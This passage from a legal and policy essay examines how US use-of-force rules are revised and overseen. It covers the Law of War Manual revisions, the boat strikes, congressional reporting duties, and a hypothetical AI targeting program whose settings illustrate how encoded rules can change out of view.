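Senator John Cornyn of Texas blocked Gaiser's nomination as a judge by withholding the approval that home-state senators traditionally give. Cornyn complained that Gaiser was not from Texas, that nobody had vetted him and that the White House had not consulted Cornyn, according to the Associated Press' *Cornyn blocks top Justice Department official nominated for judicial vacancy in Texas*. Cornyn did not object to the boat strikes. The Justice Department called Gaiser "a principled defender of the Constitution". On 30 November the White House withdrew the nomination and chose Stephen Fahey, whom Cornyn supported, as the Associated Press' *Trump withdraws judge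 nomination after outgoing Texas Sen. John Cornyn objected* reported.

His defeat is therefore poor evidence that senators punish lawyers for loosening legal limits on the use of force. The Senate had more leverage over Barron in 2014, when members of Congress made access to his opinion a condition of his confirmation. Lawmakers had read the boat-strike memo before Trump nominated Gaiser, and there is no sign that anyone used the nomination to make it public.

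### Replacing the lawyers who advise commanders

In February 2025, more than six months before the first boat strike, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He told reporters that they were not well suited to the job and that he did not want "roadblocks" to the President's orders. That September, he told senior officers that he would end "stupid rules of engagement". In 2026, the Pentagon began to overhaul the military's legal offices.

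Hegseth's reasons have some merit. A commander who has to clear lawful attacks with an overcautious lawyer may lose the chance to make them, and a Secretary is entitled to advisers he trusts. But judge advocates are a useful check partly because they can give unwelcome advice without losing their careers. The law against interfering with their advice does not stop a Secretary from choosing who gives it, and the officers who remain know what happened to their predecessors.

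NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior judge advocate at Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the boat strikes, had warned in August that they could amount to unlawful killings. More senior officials, including lawyers at OLC, overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns. The ACLU's complaint in the separate lawsuit cites reports that many officers questioned whether the strikes were legal, and that some sought private lawyers because they feared prosecution. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led the command, announced in October 2025 that he would retire years early. He gave no public reason, so his departure is weak evidence of his views on the strikes' legality.

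If the NBC report is accurate, at least one military lawyer still objected after the dismissals, as the services' top judge advocates had in 2003. OLC's reading prevailed both times. The dismissals probably matter most in cases that never reach OLC, such as a commander's question about one boat, where a military lawyer's frank answer may be the only check.

### When a presidential finding is data

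Little is publicly known about how the military chooses which boats to strike, and software like the hypothetical targeting program may play no part. But the legal reasoning would be easy to encode, and a program built around it could become more permissive without anyone editing a rule.

In the earlier example, a technician added the smugglers' name to the first setting, so a comparison of the old and new files would reveal the change. Suppose instead that the first setting had no names in it. It tells the program to treat as enemy forces "every group on the President's current list", and the list is a separate file that the White House maintains, much as OLC reportedly attached a list of groups to its opinion. The President declares the smugglers hostile and their name goes into that file:

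| | Before the declaration | After it |
|---|---|---|
| First setting, as written | Every group on the President's current list | The same |
| Groups on the list | The armed group | The armed group and the smugglers |
| Vehicles recommended | 34 | 84 |
| Expected civilian deaths if a strike on an armed group's truck would also kill three smugglers | 3 | 0 |

The last row shows a second effect. Suppose the third setting requires a senior commander's approval when a strike would probably kill more than two civilians. Before the declaration, the three smugglers standing near the truck are civilians, so the strike goes to the senior commander. Afterwards, the program counts them as enemy fighters, and a junior officer can approve the strike, although nobody has changed the third setting either.

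An auditor comparing the settings before and after the declaration would find no difference, and an OLC opinion that defers to the President's findings may not need to change when he makes a new finding.

A rule that covers a group's "affiliates" is even looser. No list can name all of them, so a trained model would have to estimate who is affiliated, perhaps from phone contacts or shared routes. A lawyer can check whether the President declared a cartel hostile, but would find it much harder to check why the model classified a particular fisherman as working for that cartel.

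Some dependence on outside data is unavoidable, because enemies change faster than anyone can rewrite and test software. The same design could work well if the list held only groups that Congress had named, or if someone outside the White House had reviewed the evidence for each entry. The danger is in combining a list that updates automatically with a legal opinion that covers whatever is on it. Even if two officials had to sign every change to the settings, they would not have been asked about the smugglers, because adding a group to the list does not change the settings.

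## Public revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual

OLC opinions on the use of force usually become public years late, if at all. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, however, has been public since June 2015, and the Pentagon has revised it three times, largely in response to critics. It is therefore the best available test of whether publishing a legal interpretation improves it.

The first edition ran to 1,180 pages and 6,916 footnotes. Lawyers from across the department, organised as the Law of War Working Group, prepare the revisions, and the General Counsel's office issues them. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Caroline Krass, who was General Counsel in 2023, called the manual "authoritative legal guidance" for the department's personnel. It is not a statute or an order. Experts from the State Department and OLC helped draft it, but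 neither department signed off on the result, according to The New York Times' *To Protect Civilians, Pentagon Tightens Rules on Combat* (2016). OLC can overrule the manual in any particular case, but most questions never reach OLC, and for those judge advocates probably consult the manual first.

The manual's drafters expected mistakes. Newton notes in *Framing Thoughts on the DoD Law of War Manual and this Commentary* that they offered in the preface to consider changes and explained how to propose them.

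### Journalists: thirteen months

The 2015 manual called journalists civilians "in general" but added that some could be "unprivileged belligerents", a category that includes spies and guerrillas and has no right to prisoner-of-war status. It said that reporting could resemble "collecting intelligence or even spying", advised reporters to get permission from "relevant authorities", and noted that states might need to censor their work.

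Press groups feared that a commander could use this wording to hold a reporter indefinitely without charge. They had reason to worry, because American forces in Iraq had detained many journalists over their contacts with enemy fighters, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Pentagon’s revised Law of War Manual recognizes role of independent journalists* (2016). The Pentagon replied that it had meant only spies posing as reporters and reporters who took up fighting. Its lawyers met the press groups, and on 22 July 2016 the department released a new section. The department removed the comparison with spying and directed commanders to avoid mistaking a reporter's meeting with the enemy for membership of the enemy's forces.

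The Committee to Protect Journalists called the changes a "seismic shift". Carnahan (2017), in *United States*, a survey of that year's legal developments, thought them "more cosmetic than substantive", because the 2015 text had already stated that journalism is not participation in fighting, and a journalist who directs artillery fire still loses protection. Carnahan is right about the law, but the press groups had complained mainly about how a commander would read the passage, and on that point they got most of what they wanted. However, the law professor David Glazier objected that the manual still listed "false use of journalist credentials" among the deceptions that governments could be allowed to use, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Pentagon revises war manual to emphasize protections for journalists*.

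### Human shields and factory workers: eighteen months

The 2015 text on proportionality mattered more. A dozen or more provisions let commanders leave certain people near a target out of the calculation of civilian harm. They excluded munitions workers and medics because these people had supposedly accepted the risk of being there. They also excluded human shields, including people the enemy had forced into that role, because the drafters reasoned that counting them would reward the enemy for using them.

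Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, published his first criticism of the manual ten days after it came out. In Just Security's *Troubling proportionality and rule-of-distinction provisions in the Law of War Manual*, Marty Lederman, who had worked with Barron on the al-Awlaki opinions, later traced the manual's proportionality exclusions to W. Hays Parks, a Pentagon lawyer who had led work on earlier drafts. Parks had denied in a 1990 article that proportionality was binding customary law. The final drafters rejected that view but kept his exclusions. Lederman found that two of the authorities they cited contradicted the exclusions, and that only an unexplained sentence in a 2007 Navy handbook supported them. After some 25 years of drafting, the department had published one official's minority opinion as its reading of the law.

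The Pentagon issued its correction on 13 December 2016. Under the revised text, commanders "must consider" workers and human shields when they judge whether an attack would be excessive. A longer section on precautions covers the steps forces should take to reduce civilian harm. If several targets offer the same advantage, a commander must choose the one least dangerous to civilians, all else being equal. Haque told The New York Times that the change on involuntary shields protected "pretty much every civilian in ISIS-controlled cities and towns".

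In a speech on 28 November, General Counsel Jennifer O'Connor suggested that commanders could give weight to a civilian's "choice" to work at a military site. Lederman and two colleagues criticised this. The new edition came out about two weeks after the speech, and Lederman noted in Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* (2016) that the express suggestion had apparently disappeared.

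The Pentagon rejected or ignored several other criticisms:

- **A discount for the enemy's fault.** Commanders may still treat the enemy's responsibility for placing workers or voluntary shields near a target as "a factor" in judging whether their deaths are excessive. Haque answered in Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense’s Law of War Manual* that the enemy's wrongdoing changes neither the number of people killed nor the military advantage, and that attackers can rarely tell who volunteered.
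- **Military medics and the wounded.** They stayed outside the proportionality calculation, though forces must take precautions to spare them. The law professor Geoff Corn defended this compromise in Just Security's *Initial Observations on the Law of War Manual Revision*. Lederman pointed out that the Joint Chiefs' 2009 method for estimating collateral damage does count them, so two official documents gave different totals for the same strike.
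- **Checking the target.** Corn was surprised that the new list of precautions omitted verifying what the target was.
- **Doubt.** Officials left the passage on doubtful cases alone, explaining that it was not the subject of this update.

### Who counts as a civilian in case of doubt: eight years

The First Additional Protocol, which the United States never ratified, requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. In 2015 the Pentagon's lawyers wrote that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists". They argued that such a presumption might require more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix with civilians.

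Ryan Goodman made the fullest case against the manual's refusal to presume that people are civilians when their status is in doubt, in a 2022 Just Security article, *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*. The two sources that the drafters cited discussed only buildings and other objects. In the negotiations of the 1970s, the American delegation had worried about a presumption for objects but had supported one for people. Goodman thought the department's position came from reviews by the Joint Chiefs in 1982 and 1985, which treated the presumption as a ban on attacking whenever any doubt remained, though it is only a starting point that evidence can overcome. He could identify this misreading only because the government had since declassified the reviews. He also found that a 2019 Army and Marine Corps handbook already told troops, as a matter of practice, to treat people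 as civilians when their status was in doubt.

In March 2022 Krass promised a House committee that she would review the passage. She released the revised version on 31 July 2023. Commanders now "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. A new section covers verifying targets, a step that Corn had found missing in 2016. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on the West Point law blog Articles of War, remarked that the critics' concerns "fell on deaf ears in 2016".

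This time much of the criticism came from people who thought the Pentagon had gone too far. One contributor to the Articles of War series reported that every military practitioner they had spoken to disliked the change, because some doubt almost always exists and the manual does not fix how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023) warned in Lawfare of confusion over how to apply it. This objection is fair. Under the new text, the hypothetical targeting program should treat a truck it can't identify as protected, a default that a program locked to the 2015 text would lack. But the new text doesn't specify whether the second setting should be 0.95 or 0.70.

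### What publication contributed

Throughout these years, the text was public, organised critics were reading it and the General Counsel's office could amend it. Corrections still took between 13 months and eight years. The Pentagon published no revision between December 2016 and July 2023, although the arguments against the passage on doubt were already in print. Publication let critics respond to the manual's exact wording and build on earlier criticism, but the timing of revisions depended on officials. Krass had a question from Congress to answer, and she worked for a Secretary, Lloyd Austin, who had made protecting civilians a priority.

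The three revisions all came under Presidents Obama and Biden, and all mainly added protection. The manual is therefore weak evidence of how a government that wants looser rules and doesn't mind criticism would act. It was also fairly easy to correct, because no current operation depended on the disputed passages as the boat strikes depend on OLC's memo. Evidence that the revisions changed strikes is missing. The 2019 handbook suggests that, in doubtful cases, the revisions put existing practice into writing.

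The Pentagon does not appear to have revised or withdrawn the manual in 2025 or 2026, or to have announced a rewrite. In August 2026 the Department of Defense General Counsel's page, *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*, still directed readers to it. But other protections have changed. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Hegseth abolished the "civilian environment teams" that worked to limit harm to civilians.

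In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Pete Hegseth promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". Declaring that no quarter will be given is a threat to kill those who surrender. A former lawyer in the Pentagon's General Counsel's office replied that the department's manual calls such statements war crimes, as Alaska Native News' *‘No Quarter’ Declaration by Pete Hegseth ‘Constitutes a War Crime’* reported. Critics could have cited the Hague Convention of 1907 without the manual, but the manual let them show that the Pentagon's own lawyers agreed such statements were illegal.

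### A targeting doctrine the public can't read

By contrast, the Pentagon did not release the new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. Officials approved the edition in April 2026, and Bloomberg obtained the text and described it that June in a report carried by NDTV.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It envisions a move to systems where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The drafters also warned against over-reliance on AI output and called for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but did not supply any. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use.

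The hypothetical program's 34 recommendations have no effect until an officer acts on them, so if she overlooks one, no strike follows. If the program initiated the attacks and she only monitored them, any attack she overlooked would go ahead, even if the program had misidentified the truck. The word "actions" in the doctrine may mean something much milder, such as moving a drone to get a better view. A lawyer outside the government could ask the Pentagon to define the word, as Haque and Lederman did with "human shields", but only after reading the passage in context.

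The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement about the present is compatible with the doctrine, since the chapter describes a possible future. The Joint Staff said the revision drew on several years of exercises and wargames. Neither explanation accounts for withholding a document that is not classified. The latest edition the public can read dates from 2018. The Biden administration's September 2024 edition is also unavailable, so the withholding did not begin with Hegseth.

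### Could outsiders correct a settings file?

Suppose a truck belonging to the armed group is parked at a munitions factory, and a strike would probably kill 12 workers. A senior commander must still approve anything above two expected civilian deaths. The programmer has to turn the manual's wording into a way of counting:

| How the program counts workers | Expected deaths counted | Senior approval? |
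|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out, as the 2015 text allowed | 0 | No |
| Counts each one fully, as critics of the discount want | 12 | Yes |
| Counts each as one-tenth, because the enemy put them at risk | 1.2 | No |

Since December 2016 the Pentagon has required commanders to consider the workers but has let them treat the enemy's responsibility as a factor. A programmer who encodes that factor must give it a number, whereas a commander can leave its size vague, and the manual gives no basis for choosing or ruling out one-tenth. If the Pentagon published the counting rule, critics could dispute the number directly, a more precise argument than the one they had over the manual.

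Publishing every setting would be unwise, because an armed group that knew the required certainty could try to keep certainty about its trucks just below that level. Publishing the counting rule and the default for unidentified vehicles would help an enemy much less, and the manual's worst mistakes would have ended up in those two settings. The Pentagon could also publish the reason for each change. It produced an itemised list of changes to the journalist section, part of which appears in Military Reporters and Editors' *Pentagon’s Law of War manual revises military journalists’ status* (2016). One entry explains a new reference to press policies, and another records a corrected cross-reference in two footnotes. A settings file could include the same kind of note beside every value.

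Organised criticism would be harder to reproduce for a program. Any lawyer can read a paragraph on human shields, but few can predict what a program will do from its settings. Outsiders would need worked cases like the factory, run again after each update, and somewhere to send objections. The manual has one responsible office, while a program's settings may belong partly to a contractor, a headquarters and the commander using it that week.

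Delay in correcting a rule would also do more harm in software. Lederman thought that nearly all commanders would consider expected harm to medics whatever the manual required, so human judgement limited the damage while the Pentagon considered its revisions. A program that left out the factory workers would do so on every run until someone changed it.

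## What the President must tell Congress about the legal basis for force

A question from Congress helped get the Law of War Manual corrected in 2023, but members could ask it only because the manual was public. For decisions that officials make in private, Congress relies on laws that require the President or the Secretary of Defense to tell certain members what has happened and on what authority. None of the reporting laws described here sets a penalty for officials who fail to report.

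### Reporting the use of force

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Nixon's veto. The resolution, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. The President must also report in writing within 48 hours when he sends forces into actual or imminent hostilities, sends combat-equipped forces into a foreign country, or substantially enlarges a combat-equipped force already there. The report must state the circumstances, the constitutional and legislative authority for the action, and its expected scope and duration.

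The 60-day limit applies only to actual or imminent hostilities. The President must end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it or extends the period. He may take up to 30 more days if the safety of withdrawing troops requires it. Under the U.S. Code, the period starts when he files the report or when the report was due, whichever is earlier, so failing to report does not delay the deadline.

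Congress originally planned to enforce this by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President for signature. The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, left little doubt that such a resolution could not bind him. Congress then created a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which he can veto. In practice, stopping a war the President wants to continue takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

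Presidents also usually write that they are reporting "consistent with" the resolution, which avoids conceding that it binds them. Only one report, President Ford's in 1975 on the rescue of the ship Mayaguez, cited the hostilities clause that starts the 60-day clock, and by then the fighting was over.

The 2024 defence authorisation act, one of the annual laws that set Pentagon policy, added a duty to report individual incidents. Section 1230, now in the U.S. Code, covers any incident in which American forces are involved in "an attack or hostilities", whether offensive or defensive. The report must give the legal authority, the parties and the casualties. The President need not submit one if he reports the incident under the War Powers Resolution or had already reported that the forces involved were operating under a specific authorisation from Congress.

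### Reporting a new legal position

Section 1264 of the 2018 act comes closest to covering reinterpretation. As now codified, it requires the President to notify eight committees within 30 days of any change to the "legal and policy frameworks" for using force, and to give the legal, factual and policy justification. He must also submit a yearly report listing every group he may lawfully attack under the 2001 authorisation and the criteria for treating a person as a lawful target or a member of such a group. The list and criteria together nearly describe the first setting in the hypothetical targeting program.

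The yearly report and the 30-day notices must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The unclassified part of the yearly report must include every change with its justification, and the President must publish it when he submits it. This publication duty does not expressly cover the 30-day notices. Biden's *Letter to Certain Congressional Committees* (2022) gave one such notice in November 2022, but the policy memorandum containing the changes was in the classified annex, so the public could learn that the rules had changed but could not read the new ones.

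Section 1264 does not define "frameworks" or "change". An administration could say that a new OLC opinion merely applies the existing framework to a new enemy, and under that reading it would not have to notify Congress.

A third law, section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers "sensitive military operations". These are lethal or capture operations aimed at specific individuals, operations in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners, and hostage rescues. The Secretary of Defense must notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after each operation. The notices are not meant for the public, and the committees must protect any classified information in them.

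### Reporting changes to the rules on autonomous weapons

Three newer laws concern Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. After updating the directive in January 2023, the Pentagon would not confirm whether any weapon had gone through the approval process, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023). Congress responded that December with section 251 of the 2024 act. *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days after any modification of the directive, describing the change and the reasons for it. The briefing can be oral, and Congress receives it after the change is made.

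The 2025 act requires the Secretary to list each year the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, exempted from review, begun reviewing or turned down, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*. The 2026 act added written notice of each waiver, with its rationale and expected duration, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. It also extended the yearly lists to legal reviews, so Congress should learn if officials waived one.

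| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipients | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution | Hostilities, or deployments equipped for combat | 48 hours | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate | Not addressed |
| 2024 act, section 1230 | Any attack or hostilities | 48 hours | Six committees | Not addressed |
| 2018 act, section 1264 | Change to legal or policy frameworks | 30 days, and a report each 1 March | Eight committees | Unclassified, with optional secret annex; yearly report public |
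| Title 10, section 130f | Sensitive military operation | 48 hours after it | Four defence committees | Committees protect classified details |
| 2024 act, section 251 | Change to Directive 3000.09 | 30 days | Four defence committees | Not addressed |
| 2025 act, section 1066 | Approvals, waivers, reviews and refusals | Yearly, 2025 to 2029 | Four defence committees | Unclassified, with optional secret annex |
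| 2026 act, section 1061 | Each waiver | 30 days | Four defence committees | Unclassified, with optional secret annex |

Section 251 may soon get its first serious test. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had 90 days. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that month to ask what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon had considered that enemies might try to provoke accidents. He had to ask by letter because section 251 does not require the Pentagon to tell Congress about a rewrite until it is finished.

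Section 251 also covers only one document, Directive 3000.09. The new joint targeting doctrine left that directive unchanged, so section 251 did not require a briefing on the doctrine.

### Libya: overruling OLC on "hostilities"

President Obama reported the Libyan operation to Congress on 21 March 2011, two days after American forces began attacking the country's air defences. Congress never authorised it, but American forces kept refuelling NATO aircraft, gathering intelligence and firing missiles from drones after the War Powers Resolution's 60-day period ended on 20 May.

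In June the White House argued that the limit did not apply because these activities were not "hostilities". Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the argument before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He said the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, escalation was unlikely and the military means were modest. His position had some historical support, since in 1975 the legal advisers of the State and Defense Departments had told Congress that they understood "hostilities" to mean active exchanges of fire.

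The New York Times reported that month that Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's General Counsel, and Caroline Krass, then the acting head of OLC, disagreed. Krass would revise the Law of War Manual's passage on doubt twelve years later. OLC had approved the start of the operation under a different test, whether it amounted to "war in the constitutional sense". According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, OLC considered it relevant that the bombing was not preparation for a ground invasion. But Krass reportedly thought the operation did count as hostilities for the purposes of the 60-day limit. The White House had asked for her view along with those of other lawyers, without requesting a formal OLC opinion, and Obama chose Koh's.

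Obama was entitled to do this if, as the executive branch maintains, OLC only exercises the President's own power to interpret the law. But the episode weakens the case for relying on OLC as a check, because a President who expects an unwelcome answer from OLC can collect several opinions and pick one.

Congress did not enforce its own limit. In June the House refused to authorise the operation but voted down a bill to cut off much of its funding. Ten members sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case in October because they lacked standing (the right to sue). The NATO operation ended the same month.

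### Soleimani: one strike, two reports

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, outside Baghdad airport. The White House sent Congress its War Powers report the next day, within the deadline, and classified the whole document. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected to the secrecy, but the War Powers Resolution does not require reports to be public.

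The White House disclosed more in mid-February, when it sent Congress a short unclassified notice under section 1264. The notice cited the President's constitutional powers and the 2002 authorisation for war in Iraq as the legal basis for the strike, and emphasised past Iranian attacks and the need to deter more. Eliot Engel, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said this contradicted the President's claim that he had acted to stop an imminent attack. If the strike reflected a change in the legal framework, the notice was almost two weeks late. Even so, because the law required an unclassified document, the public could dispute the legal theory about six weeks after the strike, whereas Barron's July 2010 opinion took almost four years to become public.

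The law on sensitive operations did not require notice of the killing of Soleimani, although he was the kind of individual target it describes, because he was killed in Iraq. From 2018 until December 2021, the law excluded operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq.

Congress passed a resolution against further hostilities with Iran. The President vetoed it in May 2020, and the Senate failed to override him.

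### Boats: an armed conflict without hostilities

Trump reported the first boat strike to Congress on 4 September 2025, so the 60 days would have ended on 3 November. Shortly before then, Gaiser, the head of OLC, told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities, according to The Washington Post. The administration explained that most of the strikes used drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

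A month earlier, the administration had told congressional committees in a confidential notice that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels. The legal permission to kill the crews depended on that claim. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because the House committee that drafted the War Powers Resolution in 1973 replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities," which it considered the broader term.

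The administration's defenders can cite Koh, who also gave weight to the safety of American forces. But he relied on several other factors, including a limited mission, and the boat campaign has continued for more than a year. If the safety of a country's forces were enough to rule out hostilities, an attacker with a large enough technical advantage would never be in hostilities, however many people it killed. The 60-day limit would then matter less as the military replaced crewed aircraft with drones.

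Two other duties can apply without "hostilities". Section 1230 also covers "an attack", and a missile strike on a boat is plainly an attack. Section 130f covers operations "in defense of foreign partners", which is close to the collective self-defence that OLC reportedly invoked. Section 1264 should have told the public the most, because it required an unclassified report by 1 March 2026 justifying every legal change of the previous year. But the section did not entitle anyone to read the OLC memo.

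### Iran: when do hostilities end?

Soon after the United States attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, Just Security complained that the administration had offered "no legal justification whatsoever". That was fair criticism of the public case for war, but the President still had 48 hours to explain the attack to Congress. According to press reports, he sent his report on 2 March. On 1 May, when the 60-day period ended, he reportedly wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities had ended, because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire in early April.

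A lasting ceasefire is a much better reason to say that hostilities are over than the distance between a drone and its operator, but the resolution does not provide for pausing the 60 days. It requires the President to terminate "any use of United States Armed Forces" covered by the report, which goes further than ceasing fire while the forces stay in place. It also does not settle whether a President gets another 60 days if fighting resumes. If he does, he could fight a long war as a series of shorter ones without asking Congress.

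According to *On the Gaiser Nomination* (Fidell and Lepper, 2026), Gaiser, the lawyer behind the boat argument, was also the chief source of legal advice justifying the war. Fidell and Lepper are military law experts who opposed making him a judge.

### Does reporting depend on the executive's consent?

Critics of these laws argue that they work only when the executive accepts that the trigger has been met. The four cases support the narrower claim that presidents seem fairly willing to report when reporting has few consequences. Their lawyers have a reason to read the trigger narrowly when a report starts a countdown. The President sent Congress an initial report every time, and in Libya, the boat strikes and Iran the dispute began when the 60-day limit was about to constrain him.

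Presidents also have some respectable reasons for reading "hostilities" narrowly. Administrations of both parties have doubted that Congress may end a military operation by failing to vote. A very broad reading would also start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock whenever a patrol came under fire.

Congress can decide for itself that a reporting requirement applies. In October 1983 it declared by law that the requirement to report hostilities had applied to American peacekeepers in Lebanon since 29 August, and it authorised them to stay for 18 months. The law took a majority in both houses and President Reagan's signature, so this remedy suits cases in which the President is willing to bargain.

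A better remedy is to choose triggers that leave less to interpret. Congress came to this gradually in section 130f. In 2013 the duty to notify Congress applied only outside "a theater of major hostilities", and from 2016 its main category, American lethal and capture operations, applied only outside "a declared theater of active armed conflict". An official could avoid giving notice by classifying the place differently. Congress removed that test in 2018 but exempted three countries by name, then dropped the exemption in 2021. The duty now depends mainly on what the forces did. The 2021 amendment also renumbered the definitions without updating a cross-reference elsewhere in the section, which still points to a paragraph that no longer exists.

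The critics' argument is strongest for legal reinterpretation. Congress may learn of a strike without a report, because strikes leave wreckage and sometimes witnesses, but a new reading of the law leaves no such evidence outside the government. If officials decide that an opinion is not a "change", the committees may never know to ask about it.

### Extending the duty to encoded rules

Existing law would catch some changes to the hypothetical targeting program and miss others:

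| Change | Closest existing duty | Must Congress be told? |
|---|---|---|
| OLC counts the smugglers as enemy forces | Section 1264 | Yes, if the President accepts that the legal framework has changed |
| A programmer lowers the required certainty from 0.95 to 0.90 | Section 1264, if the score is a targeting criterion | Arguable |
| A supplier retrains the model that produces the score | None that clearly applies | Probably not |
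| The program starts firing by itself under a waiver | Section 1061 of the 2026 act | Yes, within 30 days |

To close these gaps, Congress would have to define which software the duty covers. The term "autonomous weapons" is an awkward starting point because, as Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, nobody can agree on what it means. Most definitions also exclude a program that only recommends trucks as targets. The House Armed Services Committee's 2027 bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A narrower definition could cover any software that identifies people or objects to attack.

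The definition of a change matters even more. If a change means only an edit to the settings file, the definition misses the retrained model and the presidential list that updates automatically. Congress could instead define a change by its effect. The Pentagon would run the old and new versions on the same test cases and report any change that made more people or vehicles eligible for attack. This would catch the change that raised the farm truck's score from 0.91 to 0.96, if the test set included a similar truck.

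Commanders may adjust values daily, so reporting every edit would overwhelm the committees. Changes that tighten limits could go unreported, and small changes that loosen them could go into a periodic summary. Congress already requires something similar for cyber weapons. Under section 396 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon reports the combined results of its legal reviews every quarter and each use of such a weapon within 48 hours.

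Temporary changes need their own rule. If a commander lowers the required certainty for ten days and then restores it, notice under a 30-day deadline could arrive after the strikes are over. The law would have to preserve the duty to notify Congress even after the setting is restored, and require the notice to include the dates of the change, as the waiver law requires an expected duration.

Somebody also has to decide whether the duty applies. If the law covers only changes that the Secretary considers "significant", the Pentagon's lawyers will interpret that word narrowly, as Koh and Gaiser interpreted "hostilities". A duty triggered by installing a new version on a fielded system would leave less room for argument. The notice could follow section 1264, with the legal justification and the approving official's name in the unclassified part and the exact values in a classified annex.

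Congress would still have to decide what happens if it receives no notice. It could require the old setting to return automatically after 60 days, which would help enforce the duty to notify. The Libya episode suggests that officials would then have a strong reason to argue that the new setting was not a change.

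## Fixed or changeable legal limits

If Congress made unreported settings return to their old values after 60 days, it would favour the old values even if they were wrong. Any method of making a legal limit hard to change has this drawback. A government must rebuild the program, repeal a statute or break a contract to change a fixed rule, whether it wants to loosen the rule or correct a mistake in it. Officials can correct a changeable rule quickly, but the people it should restrain can also more easily capture it, by gaining control of the rule or of the body that guards it.

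### Arguments over entrenchment

Lawyers call a rule entrenched when the people in power would find it hard to change. The best-known American example is the Constitution, which can normally be amended only with the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Ordinary statutes lack this protection because one Congress cannot bind the next.

The classic argument for making legal limits hard to change compares a government to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Likewise, officials in peacetime can foresee that they will want looser rules after an attack. The interrogation opinions of 2002 fit this pattern. But Ulysses bound only himself, whereas a Congress or a supplier that fixes a rule constrains other people, including officials not yet elected.

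Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who later defended the Justice Department's lawyers over the torture opinion, argued in 2002 that Congress should be free to entrench statutes anyway, since much of what it does already constrains its successors. Law professors Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs pointed out in 2015 that politicians also entrench policies informally, for example by creating a group of voters who will defend a benefit.

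A software supplier can also entrench a rule informally, without any vote, if changing the rule would mean retraining a model or replacing hardware that the forces have already bought. Loose rules can be entrenched this way as well as strict ones. If the Pentagon had built the Law of War Manual's 2015 exclusion of human shields into thousands of missiles, those missiles would still have followed the old rule after its lawyers corrected the manual in 2016.

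Designing AI to follow the law would not avoid the choice between fixed and changeable limits, because the AI would still need a source for its law. Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues argued in 2025 that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should refuse illegal orders so that leaders could not use them as henchmen. That would restore some of the protection lost when machines replace soldiers who might say no. Blycha and colleagues would have such an agent apply the law in force when it acts. If the hypothetical targeting program did this, and treated the executive's current reading as the law, it would start recommending strikes on the smugglers' trucks as soon as OLC approved them. If it relied instead on what it had learned in training, the supplier's choice of training data would help determine who counts as an enemy fighter.

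### The same program, fixed and changeable

Two versions of the program, each starting from the same 34 recommendations, can face the same events.

| Event | Fixed settings | Changeable settings |
|---|---|---|
| OLC secretly concludes that the smugglers count as enemy forces | 34 recommended | 84 recommended |
| The smugglers fire rockets at American bases, and Congress authorises force against them | 34 recommended | 84 recommended |
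| A clinic opens beside three of the armed group's 34 recommended trucks | 34 recommended, including the three at the clinic | 31 recommended, once someone adds the clinic |

The fixed version makes no distinction between a secret legal opinion and an act of Congress. Supporters of fixed limits can reply that after Congress acts, soldiers may still attack the smugglers without the program's help. That is a good reply for a program that only recommends targets, but if the same list were built into an autonomous weapon, the force could not use the weapon against its new enemy.

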